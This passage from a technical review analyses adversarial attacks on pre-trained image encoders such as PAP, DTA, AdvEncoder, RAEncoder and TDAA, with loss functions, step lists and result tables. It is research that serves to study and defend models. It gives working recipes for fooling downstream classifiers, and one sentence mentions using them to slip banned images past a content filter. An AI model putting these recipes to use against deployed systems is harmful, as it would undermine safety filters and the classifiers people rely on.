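L_fuse(δ) = −E [ ‖g₁(x + δ)‖² + λ‖g₂(x + δ)‖² ]

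The constant λ sets the weight of the second layer.

The third version deals with a different problem. The average brightness and contrast of images vary between datasets, and a perturbation computed only on ImageNet may fit ImageNet's statistics too closely. Ban and Dong therefore add images of pure noise:

L_ugs(δ) = −E [ ‖g₁(x + δ)‖² + λ‖g₁(n + δ)‖² ]

In uniform Gaussian sampling, the attacker draws each pixel of the noise image n from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker repeatedly redraws μ between 0.4 and 0.6 and σ between 0.05 and 0.1.

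When Ban and Dong varied μ and σ instead of fixing both at ImageNet's values, the attack's average rose from 68.39% to 72.20% on ResNet-101 and from 69.50% to 77.80% on ResNet-50. On the MAE encoder, both versions reached 95.30%. The best mixture of photographs and noise was only 1.52 points better than noise alone on ResNet-101. PAP may therefore depend less on the encoder's pre-training images than its threat model implies.

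### Results on ten fine-tuned tasks

In 2022, Ban and Dong tested the perturbations on derivatives that they had fully fine-tuned for ten tasks: recognising cars, pets, food, textures, aircraft, birds and house numbers, and the general collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10. The table gives the average success rate (by error) over the ten tasks at a budget of 0.05. (The paper's main tables misprint two of these averages, so the 71.90 and 71.16 here come from the rates for the individual tasks.)

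| Encoder | Best older attack | L4A, first layer | L4A, two layers | L4A, first layer and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, SimCLRv2 | 59.34 (UAP-EPGD) | 66.89 | 71.90 | 72.20 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 69.28 (UAP-EPGD) | 71.16 | 72.64 | 77.80 |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 77.69 (FFF) | 94.00 | 94.42 | 95.30 |

UAP-EPGD is a universal attack on a classifier's decisions, so Ban and Dong first had to fit a linear head to the encoder. FFF (fast feature fool) enlarges the activations of every layer at once, using only the perturbation as input. Ban and Dong's attack also enlarges activations, but it concentrates on the first layer and uses real images. On the MAE encoder, these two differences raised the average by about 16 points over FFF.

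The case for attacking the first layer is weaker for the ResNets. On ResNet-50, attacking the first layer alone beat UAP-EPGD by less than 2 points, and most of L4A's advantage came from the noise images. On another ResNet-50, pre-trained with MoCo, the first-layer attack averaged 53.94%, slightly below the 54.34% of the original universal attack (UAP). Only the version with noise was clearly ahead, at 59.74%.

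The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On the MAE encoder, the version with noise exceeded 84% on every task. On ResNet-101, it reached 94.99% for pets but only 11.40% for house numbers and 14.60% for CIFAR-10. UAP-EPGD reached 61.65% on CIFAR-10 with the same encoder. Ban and Dong ran each experiment once. They scored the perturbations at four points between 1,000 and 60,000 iterations and reported the best score, but an attacker without access to the downstream classifier could not tell which point was best.

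Longer fine-tuning did not necessarily protect a derivative. After 5 epochs (passes through the training data) on STL10, one derivative classified 95.38% of clean images and 55.02% of attacked images correctly. By epoch 19, its accuracy had risen to 97.01% on clean images but fallen to 28.96% on attacked ones.

### The effect of attacking later layers

Ban and Dong then aimed the basic attack at each of the five blocks in turn. On average across the ten fine-tuned tasks, the attack worked better the lower the block was. On ImageNet, which the encoders were pre-trained on, attacks on the middle blocks worked best. This difference follows from their explanation that the middle layers are the best target until fine-tuning changes them.

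A further test on ResNet-50 kept the losses on blocks 1 and 2 and added the activations of blocks 3, 4 and 5 with a separate weight. Without the later blocks, the average success rate was 72.64%. With weights from 0.01 to 10, it stayed between 71.48% and 72.25%, and at a weight of 100 it fell to 62.44%. The early blocks were therefore the better target on average, but an attack dominated by the later ones still fooled the derivatives most of the time. On CIFAR-10, however, the heaviest weight raised the rate from 64.41% to 86.99%.

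Ban and Dong attribute L4A's success to high "gradient alignment", the average cosine similarity between the attack's gradients on two different images. When the gradients are similar, the attack pushes the perturbation in much the same direction for every image, and that direction should also work on images from an unknown task. On ResNet-101, alignment was 0.61 for L4A and 0.002 for UAP. L4A did better than UAP on the fine-tuned tasks (67% against 44%) but far worse on ImageNet (37% against 88%).

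Alignment explains only part of the results. UAP-EPGD had the lowest alignment of all the attacks on ResNet-101, yet it was the best of the older attacks. On the MAE encoder, L4A and the older SSP attack had similar alignments (0.139 and 0.128), but L4A averaged 94% and SSP 53%. Ban and Dong's supporting proof covers a single convolutional layer with random weights, which is quite different from a trained transformer.

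### DTA's objective

Zheng and colleagues dropped the assumption that one layer is the best target for every encoder. Their 2024 attack, DTA, chooses the layers separately for each image. To do this, it needs a score that the attacker can compute on the public encoder and that predicts success on an unseen derivative. They use the average token cosine similarity (ATCS) at layer k:

ATCSₖ(x, x′) = (1/|T|) Σₜ cos( gₖ(x)ₜ , gₖ(x′)ₜ )

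Here gₖ(x)ₜ is token t at layer k, and |T| is the number of tokens. The score is 1 if every token keeps its direction and −1 if every token reverses. The attack lowers it by projected gradient descent. (The printed update rule adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise the similarity, so it needs a minus sign.)

A simpler method would be to join all the tokens into one vector and compute a single cosine. In a typical vision transformer, that vector has 151,296 entries. Zheng and colleagues argue that cosine similarities between vectors with so many entries tend towards the same value, which makes them less informative. Averaging the per-token cosines also gives every token equal weight, while a single cosine gives more weight to tokens with larger norms. Suppose an image has two tokens, one of norm 10 that the attack leaves unchanged and one of norm 1 that it reverses. The single cosine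 is (100 − 1)/101 ≈ 0.98, close to the value of 1 for an unchanged image, while the average of the two cosines is (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

Averaging gave ATCS a slight advantage over the single cosine in most tests. ATCS did clearly better than the other alternatives, which included L2 distance and PAP's objective, the size of the activations. PAP's objective works well for one universal pattern, but it is evidently not the best for perturbations fitted to single images.

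To check whether ATCS predicts success, Zheng and colleagues attacked different layers of three public encoders and tried the images on derivatives fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The encoders were base-size vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet, one each with MAE, DINO and the supervised method AugReg. The lower the similarity an attack reached on the public encoder, the more often its images fooled the derivative. An attacker can therefore search for a layer to attack without sending the derivative any images.

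### How DTA searches for a layer

For an encoder with M layers, DTA works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image and attack the first layer for 3 steps.
2. If ATCS at that layer is now below a threshold of 0.25, stop and use the image.
3. Otherwise, start again from fresh noise and attack all the layers from M/3 (rounded down) to M together, by lowering the sum of their similarities.
4. Rank those layers by the similarity that each one reached, and keep the 4 lowest.
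5. Start once more from fresh noise and attack only those 4 layers.

Attacking each layer separately would take M runs for every image, while DTA takes at most three. The shortcut relies on the finding that a joint attack on the middle and deep layers ranks those layers in much the same order as separate attacks do. In a 12-layer encoder, the joint attack covers layers 4 to 12, so DTA never tries layers 2 and 3.

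The steps on the first layer are unusually large. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, each step is 0.05, which exceeds the whole perturbation budget of 10/255 (about 0.039), so two steps in the same direction take any pixel to its limit. Zheng and colleagues found that a few large steps worked better on shallow layers. They used 20 steps of 0.02 for the deeper layers.

In tests of DTA, the success rate was highest at a threshold of about 0.2 and fell at higher and lower values. DTA accepts weak attacks on the first layer when the threshold is too high, and moves to deeper layers when it is too low, even if the first layer is the better target.

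The layers where attacks reached the lowest similarity differed widely between the encoders. When Zheng and colleagues ranked single layers by success on the ten fine-tuned tasks instead, they got a similar order for two of the three:

| Encoder | Lowest token similarity | Highest success on derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | layers 1, 2 and 3 | shallow layers |
| DINO | layers 7, 8 and 9 | middle layers |
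| AugReg (supervised) | layers 11 and 12 | middle layers |

For AugReg, attacks on the deepest layers turned the public encoder's tokens furthest, as measured by ATCS, but attacks on the middle layers fooled more derivatives. Fine-tuning would explain this if it had changed the deepest layers, because ATCS measures damage to the public encoder and doesn't show how much of that damage remains after fine-tuning. DTA reduces the risk of choosing a poor layer by combining four layers, and it did better than attacks on any one fixed layer. Attacking all the layers at once did nearly as well as DTA on DINO and AugReg but less well on MAE.

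### Why the least-changed layer is not always the weakest

Ban and Dong's premise is that fine-tuning changes the early layers least, which makes them the best target. The evidence that these layers change least is fairly good, with the exceptions that Kumar and colleagues found. But they are the best target for MAE, not for DINO or AugReg. When Zheng and colleagues ran PAP against fully fine-tuned derivatives, it averaged 94.74% on MAE but 23.02% on DINO.

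The choice of layer only partly explains DINO's low figure. PAP also uses a universal pattern and a different objective, and that objective did relatively poorly in Zheng and colleagues' tests even when they aimed it at layer 8 of DINO. They isolated the layer's effect by comparing single layers with everything else fixed, and the middle of DINO also worked best there.

An early disturbance has to pass through every later layer before it reaches the head. If those layers are insensitive to small changes in texture, the downstream model may reproduce the disturbance at layer 1 and still give the right answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that MAE differs because it learns to reconstruct images, which makes its deeper layers depend heavily on shallow features. DINO and AugReg focus more on grouping images by their deep features, and they are more vulnerable at the deep layers. Nobody has tested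 this explanation directly, but MAE's results on other tasks fit it. On an object detector built on MAE, DTA and PAP lowered the precision score from 51.5 to 35.6 and 35.7, while NRDM, which Zheng and colleagues aimed at a middle layer, lowered it only to 45.8.

Damage to a middle layer can also survive fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues passed clean and attacked images through both the public encoder and its fine-tuned version and compared the tokens at layer 8. Fine-tuning had changed these tokens less for attacked images than for clean ones. Measuring how much the weights changed would not show this, because it counts every change equally, whether or not it affects the directions that the attack exploits. Zheng and colleagues compared tokens only at layer 8, and Ban and Dong compared weights rather than activations, so neither study shows how well an attack survives at each depth.

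Zheng and colleagues also link the disagreement over layers to the shift from supervised to self-supervised pre-training. Earlier attacks mostly targeted middle layers, and later ones shallow layers. Zheng and colleagues' results support this explanation only in part, because DINO is self-supervised and its most vulnerable layers are in the middle. The task an encoder learned seems to matter more than whether it was trained with labels.

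The best layer also depends on the victim. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used DINO and MAE to attack ImageNet classifiers that were not built on either encoder. They trained a generator, a network that outputs a perturbation for each image, to lower the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features at a chosen layer. For both encoders, success tended to rise with depth until the penultimate layer and then drop at the last one, which they attribute to that layer's specialisation for the pre-training task. For MAE, this is nearly the reverse of what Zheng and colleagues found for derivatives. A derivative inherits the encoder's early weights, so an attacker can exploit flaws specific to those weights. An unrelated classifier has different weights and is more likely to share the encoder's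 representation of the image's general content, which is found in the deeper layers.

Wu and colleagues also found that the choice of target within a layer matters. A transformer layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. Queries and keys together determine the attention weights, and values carry the content passed between tokens. Attacking the layer's output tokens, as DTA does, was least effective. Attacking keys worked best for DINO, and attacking queries worked best for MAE. Attacking both encoders together raised the success rate by an average of 13.7 percentage points over attacking one, which suggests that their weaknesses partly differ.

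The best part of the encoder to disturb also depends on the task. Silva and colleagues did more harm to segmentation by disturbing attention than by disturbing the embedding, on both CLIP and DINOv2. Attention was also the better target for captioning and depth estimation, while the embedding was better for classification and retrieval. An attacker who does not know the task therefore cannot be sure of choosing the best target, even with full knowledge of the encoder.

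## One perturbation or patch for every image

Unlike DTA, a universal perturbation doesn't require having each image in advance. Once the attacker has computed the pattern on surrogate images, attacking a new image takes one addition per pixel value. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, needed only about 13 minutes on one desktop graphics card to compute a pattern against an encoder for tissue images.

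### What a fixed pattern costs

A fixed pattern is usually weaker than a tailored one. Let Jᵢ(δ) be the attacker's objective on image i, for example how far δ moves its embedding. For N images and a fixed budget,

max over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢ(δ) ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over δ of Jᵢ(δ) ]

The left side is the best result for one shared pattern, and the right side is the best result when every image gets its own. If brightening a certain pixel raises the objective for one image and lowers it for another, a per-image attack can brighten the pixel in the first and darken it in the second, but a shared pattern can suit only one of them. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared patterns often fail for this reason, and trains a generator to compute a separate pattern for each image.

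Universal attacks are moderately weaker than per-image attacks. In Çağatan and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50 encoders, linear probes lost 49% of their accuracy under universal attacks and 60% under per-image attacks. After fine-tuning, the losses were 43% and 49%. Vulnerability to universal attacks also seems to carry over more consistently from an encoder to the models derived from it. Across encoders, the accuracy lost to universal attacks on ImageNet correlated at 0.93 with the loss after fine-tuning on other tasks, compared with 0.36 for per-image attacks.

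In the pathology study, Wang and colleagues compared attacks at three levels of generality, each with a budget of 20/255. The target was a linear probe that sorts tissue images into nine classes, built on UNI2-h, a vision transformer trained on pathology slides. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent, which was 97.37% without an attack.

| Pattern | On the images used to compute it | On new images |
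|---|---|---|
| One per image | 0.00 | 95.00 |
| One per tissue class | 1.42 | 29.80 |
| One for all images | 14.10 | 12.27 |

The universal pattern was the weakest on the images used to compute it but by far the strongest on new ones, where accuracy fell nearly to the 11% expected from guessing. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first two attacks used the classifier's head and the true labels, while the universal attack used only the encoder. Random noise with the same budget had almost no effect.

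### How AdvEncoder computes its pattern

PAP optimises the pixels of a universal perturbation directly. AdvEncoder, which Zhou and colleagues presented in October 2023, trains a generator, a small network that outputs the pattern:

1. Draw a vector z of 100 random numbers and keep it fixed from then on.
2. Feed z to the generator G, which outputs a pattern δ the size of an image. Clip δ to the budget.
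3. Add δ to every image in a batch of surrogate images.
4. Pass the clean and attacked images through the public encoder and compute the loss.
5. Update the generator's weights to lower the loss, leaving the encoder unchanged.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5.

Zhou and colleagues trained for 20 passes over the surrogate data in batches of 256 images. After training, the attacker can discard the generator and keep only the final δ = G(z). Since z never changes, the generator is an indirect way of searching for one pattern. Zhou and colleagues chose it because generative networks are good at producing fixed patterns, and they expected such patterns to work better on unfamiliar images.

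The loss has three parts:

L = α·L_adv + β·L_hfc + λ·L_q, with α = 1, β = 5 and λ = 1

The first part separates each attacked image from its clean version:

L_adv = log [ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

Here sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the attacked image and its clean version, sⱼ is the similarity between the embeddings of the attacked image and another clean surrogate image j, and τ is the temperature. This is essentially the contrastive loss with its sign reversed, so the attacker minimises it. For example, with τ = 1 and two other images, L_adv is about 0.11 if the attacked image has a similarity of 0.9 to its clean version and 0.1 to each of the others. If the attack changes these similarities to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, L_adv falls to about −0.75.

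The second part changes the fine detail of the image:

L_hfc = −‖H(x′) − H(x)‖₂

H is a high-pass filter, which keeps edges and texture and removes smooth areas. An embedding can move far and still stay inside its class, so Zhou and colleagues added this part to push it out. They argue that a pattern that alters texture is more likely to do this, because earlier work found that neural networks depend heavily on texture.

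The third part is meant to keep the change small:

L_q = ‖x′ − x‖₂

For a perturbation, the size penalty L_q restrains the pattern less than it appears to, because the high-pass part of the loss can outweigh it. High-pass filters are normally linear, in which case H(x + δ) − H(x) = H(δ), and the last two parts of the loss add up to −5‖H(δ)‖₂ + ‖δ‖₂. An ideal filter leaves a pattern made entirely of fine detail unchanged, so the sum is −4‖δ‖₂ and the loss falls as the pattern grows. The filter removes a perfectly smooth pattern, so the sum is +‖δ‖₂. L_q therefore mainly discourages smooth changes, and clipping limits the detailed ones.

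### The patch version

The same generator can produce a patch if the attacker pastes G(z) over a small region instead of adding it to the whole image. In the main experiments, this region is 3% of the image, in the bottom right corner. Zhou and colleagues resized all images to 64 by 64 pixels, so the patch covers about 123 of 4,096 pixels, roughly an 11-by-11 square. (Their printed algorithm also clips the patch to the perturbation budget. Taken literally, this would leave an almost black square, so the experiments probably allowed a wider range of values.)

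### Results on four tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested 14 pre-training methods, including SimCLR, BYOL, DINO and Barlow Twins. All the encoders were ResNet-18s pre-trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and the surrogate data also came from one of these two datasets. The four victim tasks were CIFAR-10, STL10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and 100 classes of ImageNet. This gave 224 combinations of method, datasets and task for each form of the attack. The perturbation budget was 10/255.

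The table covers the 14 encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, with CIFAR-10 as surrogate data. Each range gives the lowest and highest percentages across these encoders, and clean accuracy is a linear classifier's accuracy without an attack.

| Task | Classes | Clean accuracy | Success of perturbation | Success of patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 68.6–73.9 | 70.1–89.6 | 88.2–92.0 |
| STL10 | 10 | 61.2–66.0 | 45.3–68.0 | 82.4–91.6 |
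| GTSRB | 43 | 87.9–96.2 | 64.3–82.4 | 91.3–99.3 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 38.1–56.9 | 65.5–83.6 | 98.2–99.2 |

In the CIFAR-10 row, the attacker used images from the victim's own task, so STL10 is a fairer test. On STL10, the perturbations averaged 56.7% and the patches 89.1%.

A classifier that gave every image the same label would be wrong on 90% of a balanced ten-class set and 99% of a balanced hundred-class set. The patches reached about 90% on the two ten-class tasks and 99% on ImageNet, so the classifiers may have been giving nearly all the patched images one label. Zhou and colleagues' plots of the embeddings fit this explanation, since images attacked with AdvEncoder formed one cluster away from the clean images of every class.

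Encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 gave more varied results. On STL10, again with CIFAR-10 as surrogate data, perturbations succeeded on 30.1% of images for SimCLR and 71.9% for SupCon, a contrastive method that uses labels. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MoCo and SimCLR resist the attack better than BYOL, NNCLR and SupCon. This ranking may not apply to encoders trained on other data, since the attack's average success rate was highest against SupCon among the CIFAR-10 encoders (88.35%) but lowest against it among the ImageNet encoders (66.88%).

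Çağatan and colleagues also found that the name of a pre-training method does not reliably indicate how robust an encoder is. Universal attacks removed 77% of MoCo v1's ImageNet accuracy, 39% of MoCo v2's and 36% of MoCo v3's. They attribute most of the improvement from v1 to v2 to an extra non-linear block that v2 uses during pre-training. MoCo v3 lost 64% of its accuracy when a vision transformer replaced its ResNet, whereas DINO became more robust with a large vision transformer.

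AdvEncoder also disrupted image retrieval. Across six ImageNet encoders, its perturbation reduced the precision of the top ten results on STL10 from 63–81% to 22–25%. On traffic signs, the perturbation reduced precision from 84–94% to 31–46%, and the patch reduced it to 10–14%.

### Comparison with older universal attacks

Zhou and colleagues ran older attacks on six of the ImageNet encoders, using CIFAR-10 as surrogate data and STL10 as the downstream task. UAP, UPGD and NAG were designed for classifiers with labels, and NAG is itself a generator. FFF enlarges activations, and SSP increases the distance between clean and attacked features. Zhou and colleagues gave the older attacks a complete classifier, the encoder plus a head trained on the pre-training data, while AdvEncoder had only the encoder.

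| Attack | Average success (%) | Lowest and highest of six encoders |
|---|---|---|
| NAG | 15.3 | 6.8–26.2 |
| UPGD | 19.6 | 17.6–23.9 |
| UAP | 45.8 | 42.2–49.0 |
| SSP | 48.7 | 46.3–50.9 |
| FFF | 48.8 | 45.5–52.3 |
| AdvEncoder, perturbation | 56.3 | 53.0–61.7 |
| UA-PAT, older patch attack | 53.0 | 34.6–79.0 |
| AdvEncoder, patch | 88.2 | 82.4–90.7 |

On every encoder, AdvEncoder's perturbation beat all the other attacks, including PAP, whose best version averaged 42.3%. The margin was sometimes small. On MoCo v2+, AdvEncoder reached 53.22%, against 50.87% for SSP, a 2020 attack with a much simpler objective. It led the best older attack in the table by about 3.5 points on NNCLR and SimCLR and by 14.6 points on DINO. NAG also uses a generator but did worst of all, so using a generator is not enough by itself.

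The patch beat its rival, UA-PAT, by a much larger margin. UA-PAT optimises a patch directly, using the same surrogate data and patch size, so replacing pixels does not by itself explain the high success rate.

Later work still treats these attacks as the standard examples. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites PAP and AdvEncoder to show that the threat does not depend on the downstream data.

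### Which parts matter, and which surrogate images

Zhou and colleagues removed the high-frequency loss in one test and replaced the generator with direct optimisation of the pixels in another. They report that both the loss and the generator contributed to success on STL10. They did not test the contrastive loss in the same way, so its contribution is unknown.

Perturbations generally improved as the surrogate set grew from 100 images to 50,000, but patches worked well even with 100. Patch size also mattered little. In tests on CIFAR-10 with patches covering 0.5% to 5% of the image, even the smallest, about 20 pixels, succeeded roughly 80% of the time or more.

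The kind of surrogate image made a considerable difference to perturbations. Averaging Zhou and colleagues' results over the 14 ImageNet encoders gives these success rates, in percent:

| Surrogate data | STL10 task | Traffic-sign task |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.3 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.7 | 71.9 |
| STL10 | 54.2 | 68.3 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50.1 | 74.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attack works best when the surrogate data resemble both the pre-training data and the victim's data. The pre-training data mattered more here, as ImageNet was the best choice for both tasks, ahead of images from the task itself. On STL10, CIFAR-10 images did slightly better than STL10 images, possibly because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and STL10 has 5,000 labelled ones. If the attacker has neither the pre-training data nor the victim's data, as the threat model requires, the averages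 are 50% to 57% on STL10 and 68% to 72% on traffic signs.

### Transfer to derivatives of another encoder

An attacker may guess the wrong encoder. Zhou and colleagues computed perturbations on each of six ImageNet encoders and tested them on traffic-sign classifiers built on each encoder. The success rate averaged 69.8% when the encoders matched and 63.6% when they differed, ranging from 52.0% to 74.1% across the mismatched pairs. Perturbations computed on Barlow Twins lost very little effectiveness, succeeding on 67% to 73% of images with the other five encoders.

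Most success rates were between 51% and 64% when patterns computed on encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 were used against derivatives of ImageNet encoders. Patterns from BYOL were the exception, at 22% to 37%.

The similarity between these encoders probably helped the attack transfer. They all use the ResNet-18 architecture and the same small image size, and in the first test they were also trained on the same images. Pulfer and colleagues' per-image attack transferred far less well from iBOT to DINOv2.

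Universal patterns can also transfer between large vision transformers. In Wang and colleagues' pathology study, a pattern computed on UNI2-h reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52%, and that of one built on Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. The three encoders come from different developers, but all specialise in tissue images. The perturbation budget of 20/255 was also twice AdvEncoder's.

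Wang and colleagues minimised the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features. To improve transfer, they randomly masked parts of the pattern and left the attention mechanism out of the gradient calculation. Without these measures, the pattern became stronger against UNI2-h and weaker against the other encoders, because it fitted UNI2-h's attention patterns too closely. Switching between several encoders during the computation made the pattern work more evenly on unfamiliar encoders but do less damage to each encoder used to compute it.

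Crafting the pattern required only 900 images, and using all 100,000 brought no significant improvement. But the 900 were labelled images, 100 from each of the nine tissue classes in the victim's task, though the test images came from other patients. On tumour images from a different collection, the same pattern lowered accuracy by only about 20 percentage points. An attacker who knows nothing about the task should expect a drop closer to that.

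### Why patches succeed more often

A perturbation makes a small change to the original content throughout an image, so its effect depends on that content. A patch replaces the content beneath it with the same pixels, in the same place, in every image. The first layers of a convolutional encoder therefore respond to the patch in the same way each time, except near its edges, and a pattern that works on surrogate images should also work on new ones.

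The patch can also make larger changes. A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 values. On a scale of 0 to 1, changing all of them by 10/255 gives an L2 change of about 4.3. A patch covering 3% of the image has only about 369 values, but changing each by 0.5 gives an L2 change of about 9.6. Nobody has tested how much each cause contributes to the difference in success.

Perturbations sometimes fool classifiers on more images than patches do, however. When the encoders were pre-trained on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 was also the surrogate data and the downstream task, the perturbation fooled the ReSSL classifier on 87.9% of images and the patch on 61.5%. For SupCon, the rates were 93.6% and 69.2%.

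Patches are effective but much less stealthy. Zhou and colleagues put the patch in a corner, where people are less likely to notice it, but anyone who looks there can see it. A person can also cover it or crop it out, which is impossible with a pattern spread over the whole image. Zhou and colleagues describe patches as easier to use in the physical world, but in their experiments they inserted patches digitally in a fixed position. A printed patch would have to work at different sizes, angles and brightness levels.

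### RAEncoder: protecting a dataset with a universal pattern

The same technique can also protect a dataset owner's images. *RAEncoder* (Xing, Tian and colleagues, CVPR 2025) adds a universal perturbation to every image in a dataset before release. This is meant to make the images useless to anyone who processes them with a public encoder, while authorised users can remove the perturbation and recover the originals.

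RAEncoder uses AdvEncoder's three kinds of loss with different weights and the same budget of 10/255. It also uses the generator E's fixed input noise S as a key. An authorised user computes δ = E(S) and subtracts it from each protected image.

At first the key gave no protection, because the trained generator produced almost the same pattern when Xing and colleagues fed it other random noise. Anyone with the generator could therefore restore the images. Training on a single input had not taught the generator to respond differently to others, so they added three more losses that train it to output an almost blank pattern for any noise except S. In one test with these losses, the protected images fooled the classifier 85.83% of the time, and 86.11% of the time after an attempt to restore them with the wrong noise.

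On six ImageNet encoders, protected STL10 images fooled the classifiers 60.8% to 68.3% of the time, and protected ImageNet images about 99% of the time. The owner computes the pattern on the images it will protect, so these rates are not comparable with those of an attacker who lacks the victim's data. Transfer was uneven, with protected ImageNet images fooling classifiers 98.97% of the time on BYOL but only 30.84% on MoCo v2+, so an unauthorised user could choose a different encoder. The tests measured whether protected images fool a classifier, so they do not show that a model trained on those images performs badly.

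The pattern changed nearly every pixel value by close to the limit of 10, despite a loss intended to keep the change small. The protected CIFAR-10 images had a signal-to-noise measure (PSNR) of 28.26 decibels, just above the 28.1 that results from changing every value by exactly 10.

Xing and colleagues report perfect recovery of the originals, but subtracting δ can achieve this only if saving the protected image did not clip or round any pixel. A universal pattern also gives weak protection, because anyone with a single original image and its protected copy can find δ for the entire dataset. Xing and colleagues assume that outsiders have no originals, and the only informed attack they tested was guessing the secret noise.

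## Forcing a chosen answer with a target image

Zhou and colleagues designed AdvEncoder only to make classifiers wrong. A targeted attack normally raises the score of a chosen class, but an encoder without the classifier's head has no classes or scores. To force a particular answer, an attacker can choose a target image instead of a label.

### Matching another image's embedding

Let x_t be the image the attacker wants to imitate, called the target image. The attacker looks for the x′ within the budget that minimises

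J(x′) = ‖g(x′) − g(x_t)‖₂

If the encoder's outputs for the two images matched exactly, every downstream classifier that keeps the encoder frozen would give both images the same answer, for the reason Wang and colleagues gave in 2018.

An approximate match to the target's embedding can be enough. With a linear head, the attacked image is sure to receive the target's class if its embedding is closer to the target's embedding than the nearest class boundary is. The same margin condition that protects clean images from small displacements therefore helps the attacker here.

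For example, suppose the head has weights (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2, and the clean image's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), which belongs to class 1. If the target image's embedding is (0.2, 0.9), class 2 leads by 0.7. The decision boundary is then 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.49 from the target, and the head assigns class 2 to every embedding closer to the target than that. The attack can stop at (0.45, 0.75), about halfway to the target. If the target's embedding is (0.65, 0.7), class 2 leads by only 0.05 and the distance to the boundary shrinks to 0.035. A good target is therefore an image that the head classifies confidently, but the attacker cannot check this because the head is unknown.

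The attacker chooses which image to imitate, but not which label the downstream classifier gives it. If the target is a photo of a sheep, a classifier for farm animals would label every attacked image "sheep". CIFAR-10 has no sheep class, so a CIFAR-10 classifier would give them all one of its ten labels, perhaps "dog" or "deer", and a traffic-sign classifier would label them as some sign. To get a particular label, the attacker must know enough about the task to find an image that would receive it. Sometimes a rough guess is enough. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a content filter could imitate a harmless landscape without knowing the filter's labels.

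### Earlier attacks with a target image

Embedding matching is about ten years old. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao et al., 2016) perturbed one image, within a budget of 10/255, to minimise the L2 distance between its activations and a target image's in Caffenet, an ImageNet classifier. It used the layer just before the class scores. Caffenet gave the attacked image the target's label in 95 of 100 random pairs, and attacks computed on other networks succeeded for 97% to 100% of pairs. The attack never used the labels, but the head that classified the images was the network's own. Of the attacked images, 54% also fooled networks that had not been used to compute them, but those networks usually did not give the target's label.

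In 2018, Wang and colleagues used the same objective to attack heads that the attacker had not seen. Besides their face-recognition test, they attacked a classifier that also used a frozen encoder and identified 1,000 people by their irises, and 95.9% of the targeted attacks succeeded. They took the target images from the victim's task, so each image belonged to one of the head's classes.

On faces, at least 88% of the targeted attacks succeeded when they matched the target image at layer 13 or deeper in a 16-layer network, but only 1.2% did at layer 10 or shallower. Wang and colleagues explain that shallow layers represent lines and edges, and a small perturbation cannot replace one image's edges with another's. The early layers that suit PAP therefore work poorly for imitating an image.

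Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, applied the idea to image search. They altered a photo of a flower so that its embedding matched that of a building, and the search engine returned pictures of the building. They wanted to protect privacy by letting users search for copies of a sensitive photo without uploading it.

### Adversarial illusions

The target can also be a caption if the encoder places images, text and sounds in one embedding space, as ImageBind and AudioCLIP do. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* with projected gradient descent and cosine distance. They ran 7,500 steps per image, compared with 20 to 50 in the untargeted attacks on DINOv2.

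One experiment paired 100 ImageNet photos with random target labels and classified the attacked photos by the nearest caption. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, 93% received the target label on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. At 4/255, every photo did on both models. On ImageBind at 16/255, the attacked photos matched their target captions much more closely than genuine photos matched their own, with average cosine similarities of 0.96 and 0.29.

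In this setting, the attacker chooses the label by aiming at a caption, because the head compares images with captions. The attack also transferred to other tasks. When a diffusion model generated pictures from the attacked embeddings, a separate classifier assigned the chosen label to 64% of them. With clean embeddings, it assigned the original label to only 42%, so the diffusion model probably causes much of the shortfall from 100%.

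Transfer depended on how closely the encoders were related. Images computed on ImageBind always fooled a CLIP vision transformer, whose design ImageBind extends, but never fooled AudioCLIP, which extends a CLIP ResNet. Images computed jointly on a CLIP vision transformer and a CLIP ResNet fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and a partly trained version of AudioCLIP 90% of the time. Only 3% of images transferred directly to Titan, Amazon's commercial encoder, but the rate rose to 42% when Zhang and colleagues refined the images with up to 100,000 queries each.

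JPEG compression cut the attack success rate on ImageBind from 100% to 5%, but an attack that accounted for compression raised it to 88%. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) later reduced the success rate to nearly zero by passing images through a generative model before encoding them.

### TDAA and its claim to be first

TDAA (targeted downstream-agnostic attack), which Lei and colleagues presented in May 2026, appears to be the first targeted attack in the line of work that includes PAP and AdvEncoder, both of which are untargeted. Lei and colleagues tested it on many self-supervised encoders. They call it the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, but that claim is too broad. Wang and colleagues had forced chosen answers from unseen heads in 2018, and the illusions of 2023 did so across several tasks, though Lei and colleagues cite neither.

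TDAA trains a generator that computes a different perturbation for each image:

1. Choose one target image x_t and compute its embedding.
2. Feed a surrogate image x to the generator G, which outputs a perturbation G(x).
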